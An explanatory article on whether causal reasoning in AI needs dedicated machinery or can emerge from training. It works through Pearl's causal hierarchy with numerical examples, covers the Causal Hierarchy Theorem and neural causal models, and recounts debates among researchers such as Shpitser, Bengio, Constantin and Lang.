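# Is causal reasoning a distinct capability, or a computation that search and training can find?

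## What causal reasoning is and how the dispute began

Causal reasoning means working out what would happen if someone took an action, or what would have happened if things had been different, and not only what tends to occur together. Suppose patients who take a certain drug die more often than patients who do not. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it mainly to people who are already very ill. The death rates could be the same in both cases, but a doctor should stop prescribing the drug only if it is causing the deaths.

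Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about what a learning system needs in order to reason causally. Some hold that a system trained to find patterns in data will not do so until someone designs a mechanism for it. Others regard causal reasoning as one more computation, which training will find when tasks reward it. Still others doubt that the phrase names a single ability, and think a system might have one part of it and lack another. The answer matters for forecasting AI progress. In *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a discussion from about 2019 on the web forum LessWrong, one participant called causal reasoning "the biggest known unknown on the way to AGI" (a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities).

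### Sun, shorts and ice cream

The usual mathematical tool for causal reasoning is the structural causal model, a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and some noise. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out. *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling*, an essay about the limits of large neural networks, gives an example whose three variables are sun, shorts and ice cream. The sun shines on half of all days. On a sunny day, a man wears shorts with probability 0.9 and buys an ice cream with probability 0.8. On a dull day, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Wearing shorts has no effect on whether he buys an ice cream.

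The sun in this model is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either causing the other. Ilya Shpitser, who studies causal inference at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of siblings' eye colours in *All of Ilya Shpitser's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's collection of his remarks. The correlation between them is stable, but nobody would say that one child's eye colour causes the other's.

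Of 1,000 days, 500 are sunny. The man wears shorts on 450 of the sunny days and buys ice cream on 360 of those. He also wears shorts on 50 dull days and buys ice cream on 10 of them. He therefore buys ice cream on 370 of the 500 days he wears shorts, so P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.74. On the 500 days without shorts, he buys it 130 times, a rate of 0.26. A record of only his shorts and ice cream would show a strong association between them.

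An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Suppose that the man's wife hides his trousers every morning and he has to wear shorts whatever the weather. Half of the 1,000 days are still sunny, and he buys ice cream on 400 of those. He buys it on 100 of the dull days. So P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 500/1,000 = 0.5, and the figure would be the same if she hid his shorts instead. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the weather:

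P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

Seeing the man in shorts is evidence of sun and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, but if we put him in shorts ourselves, the probability stays at 0.5.

A rival model has no sun in it. The man tosses a coin to decide whether to wear shorts, and wearing them raises the probability that he wants ice cream from 0.26 to 0.74. Over 1,000 days this model also gives 370 days with both, 370 with neither, 130 with only shorts and 130 with only ice cream. A diary of shorts and ice cream would therefore look the same whichever model was true, however many years he kept it. But in the rival model the answer to the question about hidden trousers is 0.74, because there the shorts cause the desire for ice cream.

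Recording the weather as well would rule out the coin-tossing man, because the diary would then show that shorts make no difference to ice cream once the weather is known. It would not rule out a third model, in which shorts cause sunshine and sunshine leads to ice cream. With suitable probabilities, that model reproduces the full record of all three variables exactly, and it again gives 0.74 for do(shorts). People reject it because they know from outside the diary that clothes do not control the weather. An experiment would also settle the matter, by choosing the man's clothes at random for a few months and counting the ice creams.

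Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already happened. Yesterday the man wore shorts and bought an ice cream. Would he have bought it if he had worn trousers? Answering with a structural causal model involves using what happened to narrow down the noise, changing the variable in question, and running the rules again with the same noise. In the sun model, the rule for ice cream does not involve clothing, so he would certainly still have bought it.

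In the rival model, the answer depends on the exact form of the rule. Suppose the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, and the man buys ice cream when wearing shorts if the number is below 0.74. In one version of the rule, he buys it when wearing trousers if the number is below 0.26. Had he worn trousers yesterday, he would still have bought ice cream with probability 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. In another version, he buys it when wearing trousers if the number is above 0.74. His overall probability of buying ice cream in trousers is still 0.26, but he would certainly not have bought it yesterday. No experiment on shorts and ice cream could distinguish the two versions, because they give the same probabilities for every intervention.

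| Question | Sun causes both | Shorts cause ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is ice cream on a day when he wears shorts? | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| How likely is ice cream if someone makes him wear shorts? | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| He wore shorts and bought ice cream. Would he have bought it in trousers? | Yes, certainly | 0.35 or 0, depending on the rule |

The rows of the table are the levels of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the causal hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual. Answers at one level do not in general determine the answers at the next, and a theorem shows that this gap is not limited to examples like this one.

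### Weights, architectures and training

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. Engineers choose its architecture, the fixed design that specifies how many layers it has, what each computes and how they connect. Training then sets its weights, the adjustable numbers in the formula, which number in the billions for a large network.

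Training is usually a form of local search, which improves a candidate by making small changes and keeping those that help. In gradient descent, the standard method, a computer works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error, shifts all the weights a little in the helpful direction, and repeats this millions of times. Evolution involves no such calculation, since copies vary at random and the better ones reproduce. Either process can stall where no small change helps, even though a much better solution exists further away.

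Local search can also be used to find architectures. To score a design, the searcher has to train a network built to it, at least for a while, so each step includes a search over weights. Testing a thousand designs takes roughly a thousand training runs, unless the searcher finds a shortcut. The claim that "search will find" causal reasoning can therefore mean two things. One is that weights that carry out causal reasoning already exist within current architectures and ordinary training can reach them. The other, which would require much more computation, is that although current architectures may be inadequate, an automated search would find a better one without anybody having to understand causality first. Evidence against the first claim does not rule out the second.

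Even where suitable weights exist, training may find others that fit the data just as well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these solutions over others. For example, two models fit the diary of shorts and ice cream perfectly, and only an inductive bias, or knowledge from elsewhere, could favour the right one.

Three kinds of training come up repeatedly in the dispute. One is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on rewards that follow from its own actions. For example, a program can play a game against itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The agent's moves are interventions, at least within the game.

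Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. Developers first train large language models this way, by having them predict human text. The post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* uses Pearl's notation to argue that training on a fixed body of text teaches a model P(X | Y), the probability of X given that Y was observed, whereas a model that interacts with users and the world needs P(X | do(A)), the probability of X if the model takes action A.

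Meta-learning is training across many tasks so that the trained system itself learns quickly on a new one. During the new task, the weights stay fixed and the network learns through changes in its running state. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* argued that every intelligent system trained by reinforcement would have to do this, because intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly. If that is right, a network could in principle learn a procedure for discovering causes and apply it to situations that were not in its training.

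### What people mean by "genuine"

Much of the disagreement is about what the word "genuine" means. In a LessWrong discussion of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, a sceptic wrote that reinforcement learning with known architectures could never produce "genuine" causal reasoning. At best, the sceptic thought, training would produce a program with the same policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) as a true causal reasoner. Another participant asked what "genuine" was supposed to mean. People use the word in at least three senses.

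Some people use "causal reasoning" to mean giving right answers at all three levels of the hierarchy. By this standard, a system that answers 0.74, 0.5 and "yes, certainly" for the man in shorts has done all that is required. An agent that always acts like a causal reasoner also counts as one, so the sceptic's remark about AlphaStar is hardly a criticism. The standard's weakness is that a list of memorised answers would meet it.

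A stricter test requires a system's answers to stay correct under distribution shift, a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. Suppose the man moves to a town where the sun shines on one day in ten, and his habits stay the same. In 1,000 days he now wears shorts on 90 sunny days and 90 dull ones, and buys ice cream on 72 of those sunny days and 18 of the dull ones. P(ice cream | shorts) has dropped from 0.74 to 0.5, and P(ice cream | do(shorts)) from 0.5 to 0.26. A system with the sun model can work out both new values after correcting one number, the frequency of sun. A system that had learned only that he buys ice cream on 74% of the days he wears shorts would be wrong from the first day. Researchers call this causal confusion, which means relying on a correlate of the right answer that is not its cause, and so failing when the correlation breaks. In the comments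 on *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling*, a defender of the essay applied the same test to mathematics, distinguishing "doing a good job on a certain distribution of math problems" from doing mathematics robustly.

Other people want the system's internal process to mirror the causal structure. One part of the network's state would represent the sun and another the shorts. Changing the sun part would change the predictions for both shorts and ice cream, while changing the shorts part would not affect the prediction for ice cream. The defender of the causal confusion essay treated whether a system has this internal structure as a separate question from how it behaves, and thought it likely to be critical for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

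The same system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The list of memorised answers passes a test of behaviour in the old town but fails in the new one. A network might also contain the correct causal structure but estimate the probabilities badly, so that it passes an inspection of its internals but fails a test of its answers. Researchers have built separate tests for several of these properties, and a claim that a model "can" or "cannot" reason causally means little unless we know which property was tested.

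### The exchange of 2018

An early and unusually clear version of the argument took place in the comments under Richard Ngo's *Deep learning—deeper flaws?* (2018). Ngo, an AI researcher, had published the essay on a personal blog in March and posted it to LessWrong on 24 September. It summarised four critiques of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Two of them concerned causation. Pearl had argued that deep learning works at the level of association, and that no system can work out the effects of actions from associations without a causal model, because an action overrides the causes that normally operate. The psychologist Gary Marcus had listed ten limitations of deep learning, including, in Ngo's blog version, that it "cannot distinguish causation from correlation". Ngo still expected the next breakthroughs to come from some kind of neural network, but judged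 several of the objections to be far from solved.

The discussion began with a comment defending scale. The commenter wrote that people had often declared a problem beyond neural networks, and that larger networks with more data and minor changes to the algorithms had then solved it. It seemed to the commenter that reinforcement learning combined with meta-learning might solve most of the problems in the critiques, given a wide enough range of environments.

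Shpitser rejected this. He wrote that causal inference is generally not a regression problem, and that the trouble was "an issue of wrong tool for the job" that scale would not fix. Regression estimates one variable from others. In the diary example, 100 days on which shorts were worn give an estimate of 0.74 for P(ice cream | shorts), with a margin of about 0.04, and a million such days shrink the margin to about 0.0004. More data does not move the estimate towards 0.5, which is the probability of eating ice cream if one were made to wear shorts.

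A commenter with the username interstice replied in the *Deep learning deeper flaws* thread that reinforcement learning was already solving problems that seemed to need complex causal thinking, and gave the video game Dota 2 as an example. Interstice wrote that the algorithm had no explicit causal modelling at its lowest level, but the trained network ended up with something that served the same function, because that was the simplest way to solve a general class of problems. Interstice asked whether Shpitser could name a task involving causal inference that these methods could not solve.

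Shpitser's answer was "Anything that's not a regression problem", but he made some concessions. He agreed that reinforcement learning is not regression, and that it can handle causality because it can run what amounts to an infinite number of experiments in toy worlds. Deep learning could help it handle larger toy worlds, and some more realistic ones. It could also serve as a subroutine in ordinary causal analysis. In the shorts example, a network might estimate how ice cream depends on the weather, and a formula from outside the network would then average over sunny and dull days to give 0.5. But Shpitser objected to crediting deep learning with the causal insight in such a system, which in his view comes from the part that isn't deep learning.

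After that, the two agreed more than their tone suggested. Both accepted that a network fitted to passive data needs some causal structure around it, and that an agent acting in an environment has some. They differed over how elaborate the structure must be for human-level AI. interstice gave at least a 10% chance that it could be quite simple, perhaps a modest improvement on existing reinforcement learning combined with very large networks. Shpitser saw no reason to expect it to be simple, and pointed out that even the people building self-driving cars, at Uber for instance, relied on a stack of engineered components. That example is now dated, since Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 and companies such as Tesla and Wayve have since replaced much of the stack with learned networks, though they train those largely by imitation.

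Shpitser was right about regression, and nothing in the thread refutes him, but by his own account his argument applies only to a learner that observes without acting. The case for interstice's side was also weaker than it sounded. The claim that a Dota program contains a working causal model was inferred from how well it played, and nobody in the thread offered evidence from inside the network. The phrase "the simplest way" also assumes an inductive bias towards causal solutions, which a sceptic would want to see demonstrated.

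The two then tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. Shpitser was "fairly sure" that deep learning with reinforcement learning would "run out of steam", and offered to bet against anyone who expected it to produce human-level AI. interstice worried that the winnings might be worthless in a world transformed or destroyed by such a system, and proposed odds of 20 to 1 that no human-level AI of this kind would exist within 25 years, or by about 2043. Shpitser would have staked 20 units to win one, a good bet only if he was more than about 95% confident. He also complained that people who will not bet on their beliefs about AI have left "the path of empiricism". The thread records no agreement on these terms.

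interstice then suggested a bet that could be settled sooner, at even odds, that within five years a two-legged robot would be able to run over rough terrain using a policy learned from scratch. Shpitser declined. He said such a robot would not surprise him and would not count as progress towards general intelligence: "That's bipedalism." In 2021, within the five years, a two-legged robot called Cassie ran five kilometres outdoors at Oregon State University under a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The route was on a university campus, so it may not have counted as rough terrain.

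Dota came up as a question but never became a formal bet. By the summer of 2018, OpenAI Five, the program interstice had in mind, could beat strong amateurs at a simplified version of the game. OpenAI was surprised that standard reinforcement learning worked so well on such a complex game, according to *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018), a post on the same blog as Ngo's essay. The program lost to professional teams that August. "Dota's far from solved, so far", Shpitser wrote in the thread. Ngo asked whether he would be surprised if the program became superhuman within a few months without major changes, and Shpitser said he would not. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a version of Dota limited to 17 of its more than 100 characters.

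Both near-term predictions therefore came out much as interstice had hoped. Shpitser had said beforehand that he would not be surprised, so neither result counts against him. The two expected different outcomes only for the bet on human-level AI.

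## The view that causal reasoning needs machinery of its own

Shpitser's complaint that deep learning was the wrong tool for causal inference drew on an argument that Judea Pearl of UCLA had been making for years. Pearl pictures the causal hierarchy as a ladder and holds that a system fitted only to data, without a causal model, stays on the bottom rung. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered out of reach for systems that learn only associations. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) quotes his claim in *The Book of Why* that deep-learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions". People often omit his condition that the systems use only data from the bottom rung and have no causal model.

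*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of how much the difference can matter. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot see the resistance, but nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does, and the doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. If a health official mistook this gap for the drug's effect and gave the drug to everyone, survival would fall to 25%. If nobody took it, 40% would survive.

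### Pearl on learning as evolution

An obvious reply to Pearl is that humans evolved the ability to reason causally without anyone designing it, so a computer could repeat the process. Pearl discussed this idea in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020), an essay on his UCLA blog. He had heard a lecturer claim that all knowledge comes from observed data, which reaches us through our senses, our culture or our genes. He wrote that this claim, taken to extremes, suggests starting with a simple network about as clever as an amoeba, letting it mutate and reproduce in some environment, and waiting for an Einstein. He thought that some form of simulated evolution inspired most machine learning research.

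Pearl allowed that radical empiricism, the doctrine that all knowledge derives from experience, might describe evolution correctly. But he judged it "a bad strategy for machine learning research", mainly because it is slow. Most mutations are useless or harmful, and natural selection takes a long time to sort them. Many practical problems require a quick response to new and sparse data. In the first months of COVID-19, for example, people had to act on scattered and unreliable reports, and they relied on existing models of how epidemics spread. A causal model also helps a researcher choose which experiment to run next, because it predicts what each one would show.

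He gave two further reasons. The first is that a system has to store whatever a long search discovers in a form it can use to answer later questions, and it cannot answer questions about actions from conditional probabilities alone. The second is that the system has to explain its conclusions to people, who think in terms of cause and effect.

The argument about speed is strongest against literal evolution. Gradient descent does not depend on lucky mutations, because it calculates a helpful direction for every weight at each step. A network could also do its slow learning once, in training, and then respond quickly to sparse data, much as an epidemiologist uses a brain that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Gradient descent may still not find causal reasoning, but the slowness of mutation is a poor guide to how long it would take.

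Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, responded to the essay by email. He asked about learners that no scientist has given a theory, such as a child under three, a chimpanzee or a robot exploring on its own. He wrote that they could presumably discover causes from observations that include the results of their own or other agents' interventions. Pearl answered that a baby and a chimpanzee exposed to the same stimuli would not come to understand the world equally well, because the baby starts with "a richer inborn template". The template is like a form with blanks for causes and effects, which experience fills in, and it contains no knowledge of any particular subject. Pearl added that finding a needle in a haystack is close to impossible for someone who has never seen a needle, and that most machine learning researchers had not seen one. Bengio agreed and said he would classify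 the template as an inductive bias.

This showed that the disagreement was smaller than it had looked. Engineers can build in an inductive bias, but evolution gave the baby hers, so at least one blind search has already found the template. Pearl's remaining objection is that repeating that search would be wasteful when causal modelling already provides the answer.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

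Pearl had long illustrated the gaps between the rungs with examples. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that these gaps almost always exist. Suppose a structural causal model M* describes how the world really works. In their terms, a higher rung collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with M* on every question at the lower rung also agrees with it at the higher one. If intervention collapsed into association, anyone could build a model that fitted the records and read the effects of actions from it, even if the model was false. If counterfactuals collapsed into intervention, controlled experiments would settle every question about what would have happened.

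According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, such a collapse occurs in almost no structural causal models. The theorem covers models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and with no causal loops. Such a model's answers to all possible counterfactual questions can be written as a finite list of probabilities, so each distinct set of answers is a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. "Almost no" means that the points where a collapse occurs have no volume in that space, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have zero probability of collapsing.

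The result is stronger for the step from association to intervention, where a collapse never happens. For every model, the proof constructs a rival that fits the same records but gives different results for interventions. If some variable in the true model affects another, the rival has one hidden common cause that sets all the variables at once with the right frequencies, and nothing else in the rival has any effect.

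If no variable in the true model affects any other, the rival has to contain an effect that doesn't show up in passive records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with another drug. In the true model, one coin toss determines whether a patient takes the drug and a separate toss determines whether the patient recovers, so the drug has no effect. Each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. In the rival model, each patient has an even chance of carrying gene A and, independently, an even chance of carrying gene B. Patients with both genes or neither take the drug. Everyone with gene A recovers. Patients with only gene B would recover if they took the drug, but they never take it. Each combination of treatment and recovery again occurs a quarter of the time, but giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

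The step from intervention to counterfactuals needs a subtler construction, because most changes to a model also change the results of experiments on it. The construction therefore uses changes whose effects on those results cancel out. Suppose half of patients survive an illness whether or not they take a drug, and the other half die either way. Now suppose a tenth of each group would instead have the opposite outcome without the drug. Those in the first group now survive only if treated, and those in the second survive only if untreated. In any trial, half of each arm still survives. But if someone took the drug in the trial and died, the chance that the drug killed him is now 10% rather than zero. The general proof uses a change of this kind, made with a small enough probability, and it works for nearly any model in which chance plays some part in how the variables are related.

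A lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on would be an exception. Once experiments have established that the lamp always follows the switch, there is no noise left for a counterfactual to depend on, so we can conclude that the lamp would have been off if the switch had been off. People build such devices on purpose, so the fact that a random draw would never produce one does not rule them out in practice. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes another engineered exception. A language model's own outputs have the same probabilities at all three levels for questions that condition only on the variable at the start of the process.

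A corollary of the theorem is that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had put the same thought as a slogan, "no causes in, no causes out". But the knowledge need not be an experiment, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. In the hospital example, suppose we know that the doctors go by blood pressure and otherwise prescribe at random. The records show that 23.75% of patients have high blood pressure and that everyone treated in this group survives. Of treated patients without high blood pressure, 1.64% survive. Weighting the two groups by their share of all patients gives the effect of treating everybody:

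P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

Every number in the calculation comes from passive records. What makes it a causal calculation is the assumption about how the doctors decide.

### Networks that can represent any causal model

Neural networks can approximate practically any function, which might suggest that a large enough network would learn causal structure from enough data. Xia and colleagues tested this reasoning mathematically. They defined a neural causal model, in which each variable has its own network that takes the variable's direct causes and some random numbers as inputs. They proved that neural causal models are expressive enough to match any structural causal model's answers at all three levels.

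They then proved that the hierarchy theorem applies to these models too. A neural causal model can reproduce passive records perfectly and still be wrong about interventions, because other settings of its weights would reproduce the records equally well but imply different effects. Adding weights does not help, because the right setting exists but the records are not enough to identify it.

As a remedy, Xia and colleagues proposed building in a causal diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each network receives input only from the direct causes in the diagram, and two networks share random numbers only where the diagram allows a hidden common cause. Gradient descent then trains two copies of the whole model to reproduce the records, while making the effect in question as large as possible in one copy and as small as possible in the other. If both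 copies arrive at the same figure, the diagram and the records together determine the effect; otherwise, they do not. With the diary of shorts and ice cream, and a diagram that allows for a hidden common cause, the copies would ideally finish at 0.87 and 0.37, since nobody knows what the man would have bought in shorts on the 500 days he wore trousers.

With perfect optimisation, this procedure is as powerful as the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for deriving the effects of actions from diagrams. Simulations supported the theory on eight small diagrams, four in which the records determined the effect and four in which they did not.

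This result gives some support to both views. The networks needed information about what causes what, in the form of a causal diagram that was supplied by a person rather than learned in training. Once they had the diagram, gradient descent could do a job previously done by symbolic rules, without a separate reasoning engine.

### Built-in biases towards sparse, reusable mechanisms

A more moderate view is that engineers should build in general assumptions about the usual form of causal structure and let the network learn the particular diagram. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, argued that deep learning had succeeded partly because of the biases already in its architectures, and that it needed more of them to cope with distribution shift. They called larger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient" without such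 additions. They wanted networks biased toward high-level variables with causal roles, rules that apply to many objects, few dependencies between variables, and short causal chains.

The position builds on work by the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, who holds that the world consists of mechanisms that work independently, so that changing one does not change the others. Goyal and Bengio contrast E = mc², which should hold whatever else changes, with an equation in which a country's output grows by 5% a year. The growth equation may fit many years of data and then fail when a policy changes.

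Sparse structure greatly reduces how many numbers a learner has to estimate. For 20 yes-or-no variables, a full table of joint probabilities has 2^20 entries. Since the entries sum to 1, the learner has to estimate 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 of them. If the variables fall into four independent blocks of five, each block needs 2^5 − 1 = 31 numbers, for a total of 124.

That saving comes from independence, however, not from the direction of cause and effect. A block would still need 31 numbers if we reversed every arrow inside it. To favour the right direction, the argument needs a further assumption, which Bengio set out in the lecture *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2020), that conditions usually change because of an intervention on only a few mechanisms. Switching off a lamp changes every pixel in a photograph of a room, but only one of the variables a person would use to describe the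 room.

Suppose a cause and its effect can each take ten values. A learner that models the cause first, and then the effect given the cause, needs 9 numbers for how often each value of the cause occurs and 90 for how the effect depends on it. If an intervention changes only the frequencies of the cause, this learner has to revise only the first 9 numbers. A learner that models the effect first, and then the cause given the effect, also needs 99 numbers, but it will generally have to revise all of them. The first learner can therefore adapt from far fewer examples. Bengio proposed using the speed of adaptation to discover which variable is the cause, and in small experiments with two variables this method identified it correctly.

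The method is compatible with the hierarchy theorem because its data come from both before and after an intervention, so they are not purely passive. The data need not identify the intervention, but the method assumes that the change was local. Bengio suggested that infants might learn this way by watching other people act.

Goyal and Bengio described inductive biases as "training data in disguise" and conceded that more data can make up for weak ones. They also noted that the advantage of a good bias may shrink on very large datasets. Depending on the task, a helpful bias might be worth exponentially more data, which would make training without it impractical. Their argument is therefore about efficiency, and its strength depends on how much training data and computation a developer has.

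### Constantin on agency

In April 2023 the writer Sarah Constantin used the argument for a different purpose in her essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*. She argued that an agent needs causal and counterfactual reasoning because it has to consider the consequences of its possible actions to reach its goals. She thought mainstream research was not heading in that direction. Learning about causes would require interventions in the physical world, and she expected little investment in robots that learn. Most researchers succeeded professionally through incremental work on deep networks, so she thought the advance would have to come from a few mavericks willing to spend years on a distant goal. She concluded that capable AI agents were a long way off.

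One reader objected that video games let systems make many interventions cheaply, and that companies had already trained systems on them. This is a fair point against the claim that causal learning must wait for robots, although skill in a game may not carry over to the physical world.

About a year later, Constantin wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by the essay as written. She now expected the industry to eventually build minds as fully intelligent as ours. Investors had put $675 million into the robot company Figure AI and reportedly about $300 million into Skild, which was building a general model for robots. She had assumed that unconventional researchers would get no funding, but now thought that anyone with a halfway credible plan for a better approach would get a chance to test it.

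Constantin mostly revised her picture of the industry. She still held that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, and that the models of the time lacked something important about agency. Developers have since used language models as agents on long software tasks, which makes it harder to deny outright that such models have agency. Her prediction had rested on two premises, that agents need causal models and that hardly anyone would try to build them, and the second failed. An industry with enough money to try many designs is in effect running a search, whether or not its members understand causality beforehand.

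### What the theorem requires of a learner

Without the blood-pressure readings or any information about the doctors, neither a neural network, nor a program that runs the do-calculus, nor Pearl could work out from the hospital's records what the drug does. The records are consistent with a world in which it saves lives on average and with one in which it kills. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem applies to possible worlds that generate the same data, and it assumes nothing about the learner's design. Bareinboim and colleagues note that if a system can represent only questions at one level, neither more computation nor more data will let it draw conclusions at a higher one. If the theorem proved that neural networks lacked a special module for causal reasoning, it would prove the same of people.

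So the theorem supports the claim that causal reasoning needs interventions or assumptions, but it doesn't directly support the idea of a separate module, because a module without either would face the same limit. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that causal assumptions without the right observed frequencies also leave the effects of interventions undetermined. For example, a system might know exactly how sunshine affects ice-cream sales and still give a wrong forecast because it is mistaken about how often the sun shines.

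Some recent critics of observational learning also see the training data as the problem. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that large models are converging on a shared internal picture of reality. It attributes the convergence to training on passive data with similar methods, and suggests that training under interventions might produce a different result.

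Pearl's side answers, with good reason, that no learner can try every intervention. With 20 yes-or-no variables, an experimenter can leave each one alone, set it to yes or set it to no, which makes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible interventions. If each variable has at most two direct causes and there are no hidden common causes, a causal model needs at most four numbers per variable, or 80 in all, to predict the result of every intervention. A learner that does well on combinations it has never tried must contain something that serves the same function as that model.

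Pearl made a similar point about reinforcement learning in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview in a magazine for statisticians. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. A program can learn from many chess games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, he said, but without a causal model it can infer nothing about a third move it has not tried, and it cannot work out what would happen if it combined two actions. He overstated the limits of chess programs, which could already evaluate positions they had not encountered before, but they could not have done so using only a list of actions and their results.

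This answer specifies what a successful learner must contain, but not how the learner acquires it. Xia and colleagues showed that suitable weights exist for any causal model. If the training data include interventions, the theorem neither rules out nor guarantees that gradient descent will find weights that generalise correctly to new interventions. Pearl can reasonably say that a designer who builds in the structure does not have to rely on training to find it.

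A proof that networks need separate machinery would have to concern the learner itself, and *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) attempts one. It covers three ways of adapting a language model to a task: training it further on worked examples, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and putting examples in the prompt. According to the paper, all three produce predictors that judge a new case by its similarity to earlier ones. The paper derives a mathematical limit on how well such a predictor can distinguish two causal diagrams that generate nearly the same data. It proposes moving the choice of diagram outside the network.

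This is a more direct argument for special machinery than the hierarchy theorem, but the proof applies only in the lazy regime, where training changes the weights so little that the network's internal features stay nearly fixed. Networks can also learn new features during training, and the proof doesn't cover those that do. Experiments are needed to determine whether it applies to a given language model.

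*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) makes a weaker argument of the same type. Language models calculate the probability of a text word by word, in order, whereas a structural causal model breaks a probability down by causes. The difference is real, but it concerns the order of the model's output. A doctor also explains a diagnosis one word at a time, and we cannot tell from the order of her words how she reached it.

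### The authors' views since 2025

Pearl had already given up part of his position by 2025. In the interview with Mackenzie, he said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had not allowed for text that contains causal information. He had asked ChatGPT about a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal. After some coaching, it answered correctly that the prisoner would have died even if one soldier had held his fire. Pearl concluded that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" when the data are text. But he maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and predicted that it would need coaching from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. He was judging the systems of early 2023, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

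The concession does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, because books report experimental results and the causal beliefs of their writers, which give a system trained on them more than passive measurements to learn from. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* added that ChatGPT learns people's decision-making as well as their knowledge by imitation, and so might reason causally without having acted during training. The philosophers Wu and Yu (2025) argued that structural causal models keep their theoretical value and that the idea of giving AI systems causal inference engines is not obsolete.

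In January 2026 Pearl discussed the subject again with the podcaster Sam Harris, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. He said that language models faced mathematical limits "not crossable by scaling up". In his account, they summarise models of the world that people have written down and do not discover such models from data. For instance, they learn about a medical treatment from doctors' interpretations of hospital data. Harris asked whether developers could give them the data as well, and Pearl replied that the ladder of causation prevented this, since nobody can get causation from correlation.

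His view had therefore hardly changed since 2023. He was not sceptical about machines in general, and told Harris that he saw no computational obstacle to an AI that improves itself and escapes human control. His reply about hospital data is correct for a system that only reads the records, but it does not apply to one that can also propose a trial and learn from the result, or one that combines the records with what doctors have written about how they prescribe.

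Bareinboim is also still pursuing the programme, and in July 2026 he gave an invited talk, *Towards Causal Artificial Intelligence*, at a workshop on planning with language models. Bengio has turned mainly to AI safety, but the "Scientist AI" that he and others proposed in 2025 keeps some of the earlier thinking. One part of the system would generate theories to explain data, and a separate part would use them to answer questions.

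## The view that ordinary training will find it

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that even humans are born with a special faculty for causation. In an online comment, he suggested that causal reasoning emerges quickly from an innate ability to memorise sequences of events. Someone who remembers that a ball flew away when they kicked it and stayed put when they left it alone is already close to believing that the kick makes it fly. Byrnes added that he was less confident about this than he sounded.

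Leon Lang, who wrote a doctorate on AI safety and had also worked on network architectures, made a similar case for language models in 2025. In a discussion of "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid AI progress, another reader asked him whether transformers, the architecture behind most language models, would struggle to learn causal diagrams. Lang replied that a transformer trained as an agent naturally gets causal data because it sees how the world responds to its actions. He also pointed out that humans acquired their understanding of causes through evolution, without anyone designing them.

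A participant in a discussion of inner alignment (the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goals its developers intended) wrote that we know local search can produce general intelligence, so the only question is how efficiently it can do so. The participant added that gradient descent had already proved efficient enough for image recognition, language modelling and complex video games. They could imagine it falling short of general intelligence, but would not want to bet on that.

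Together these remarks amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Causal reasoning is a computation.
2. Large neural networks can represent that computation.
3. Training on varied tasks rewards it.
4. Local search finds the solutions that tasks reward.
5. Evolution is a local search, and it found causal reasoning.

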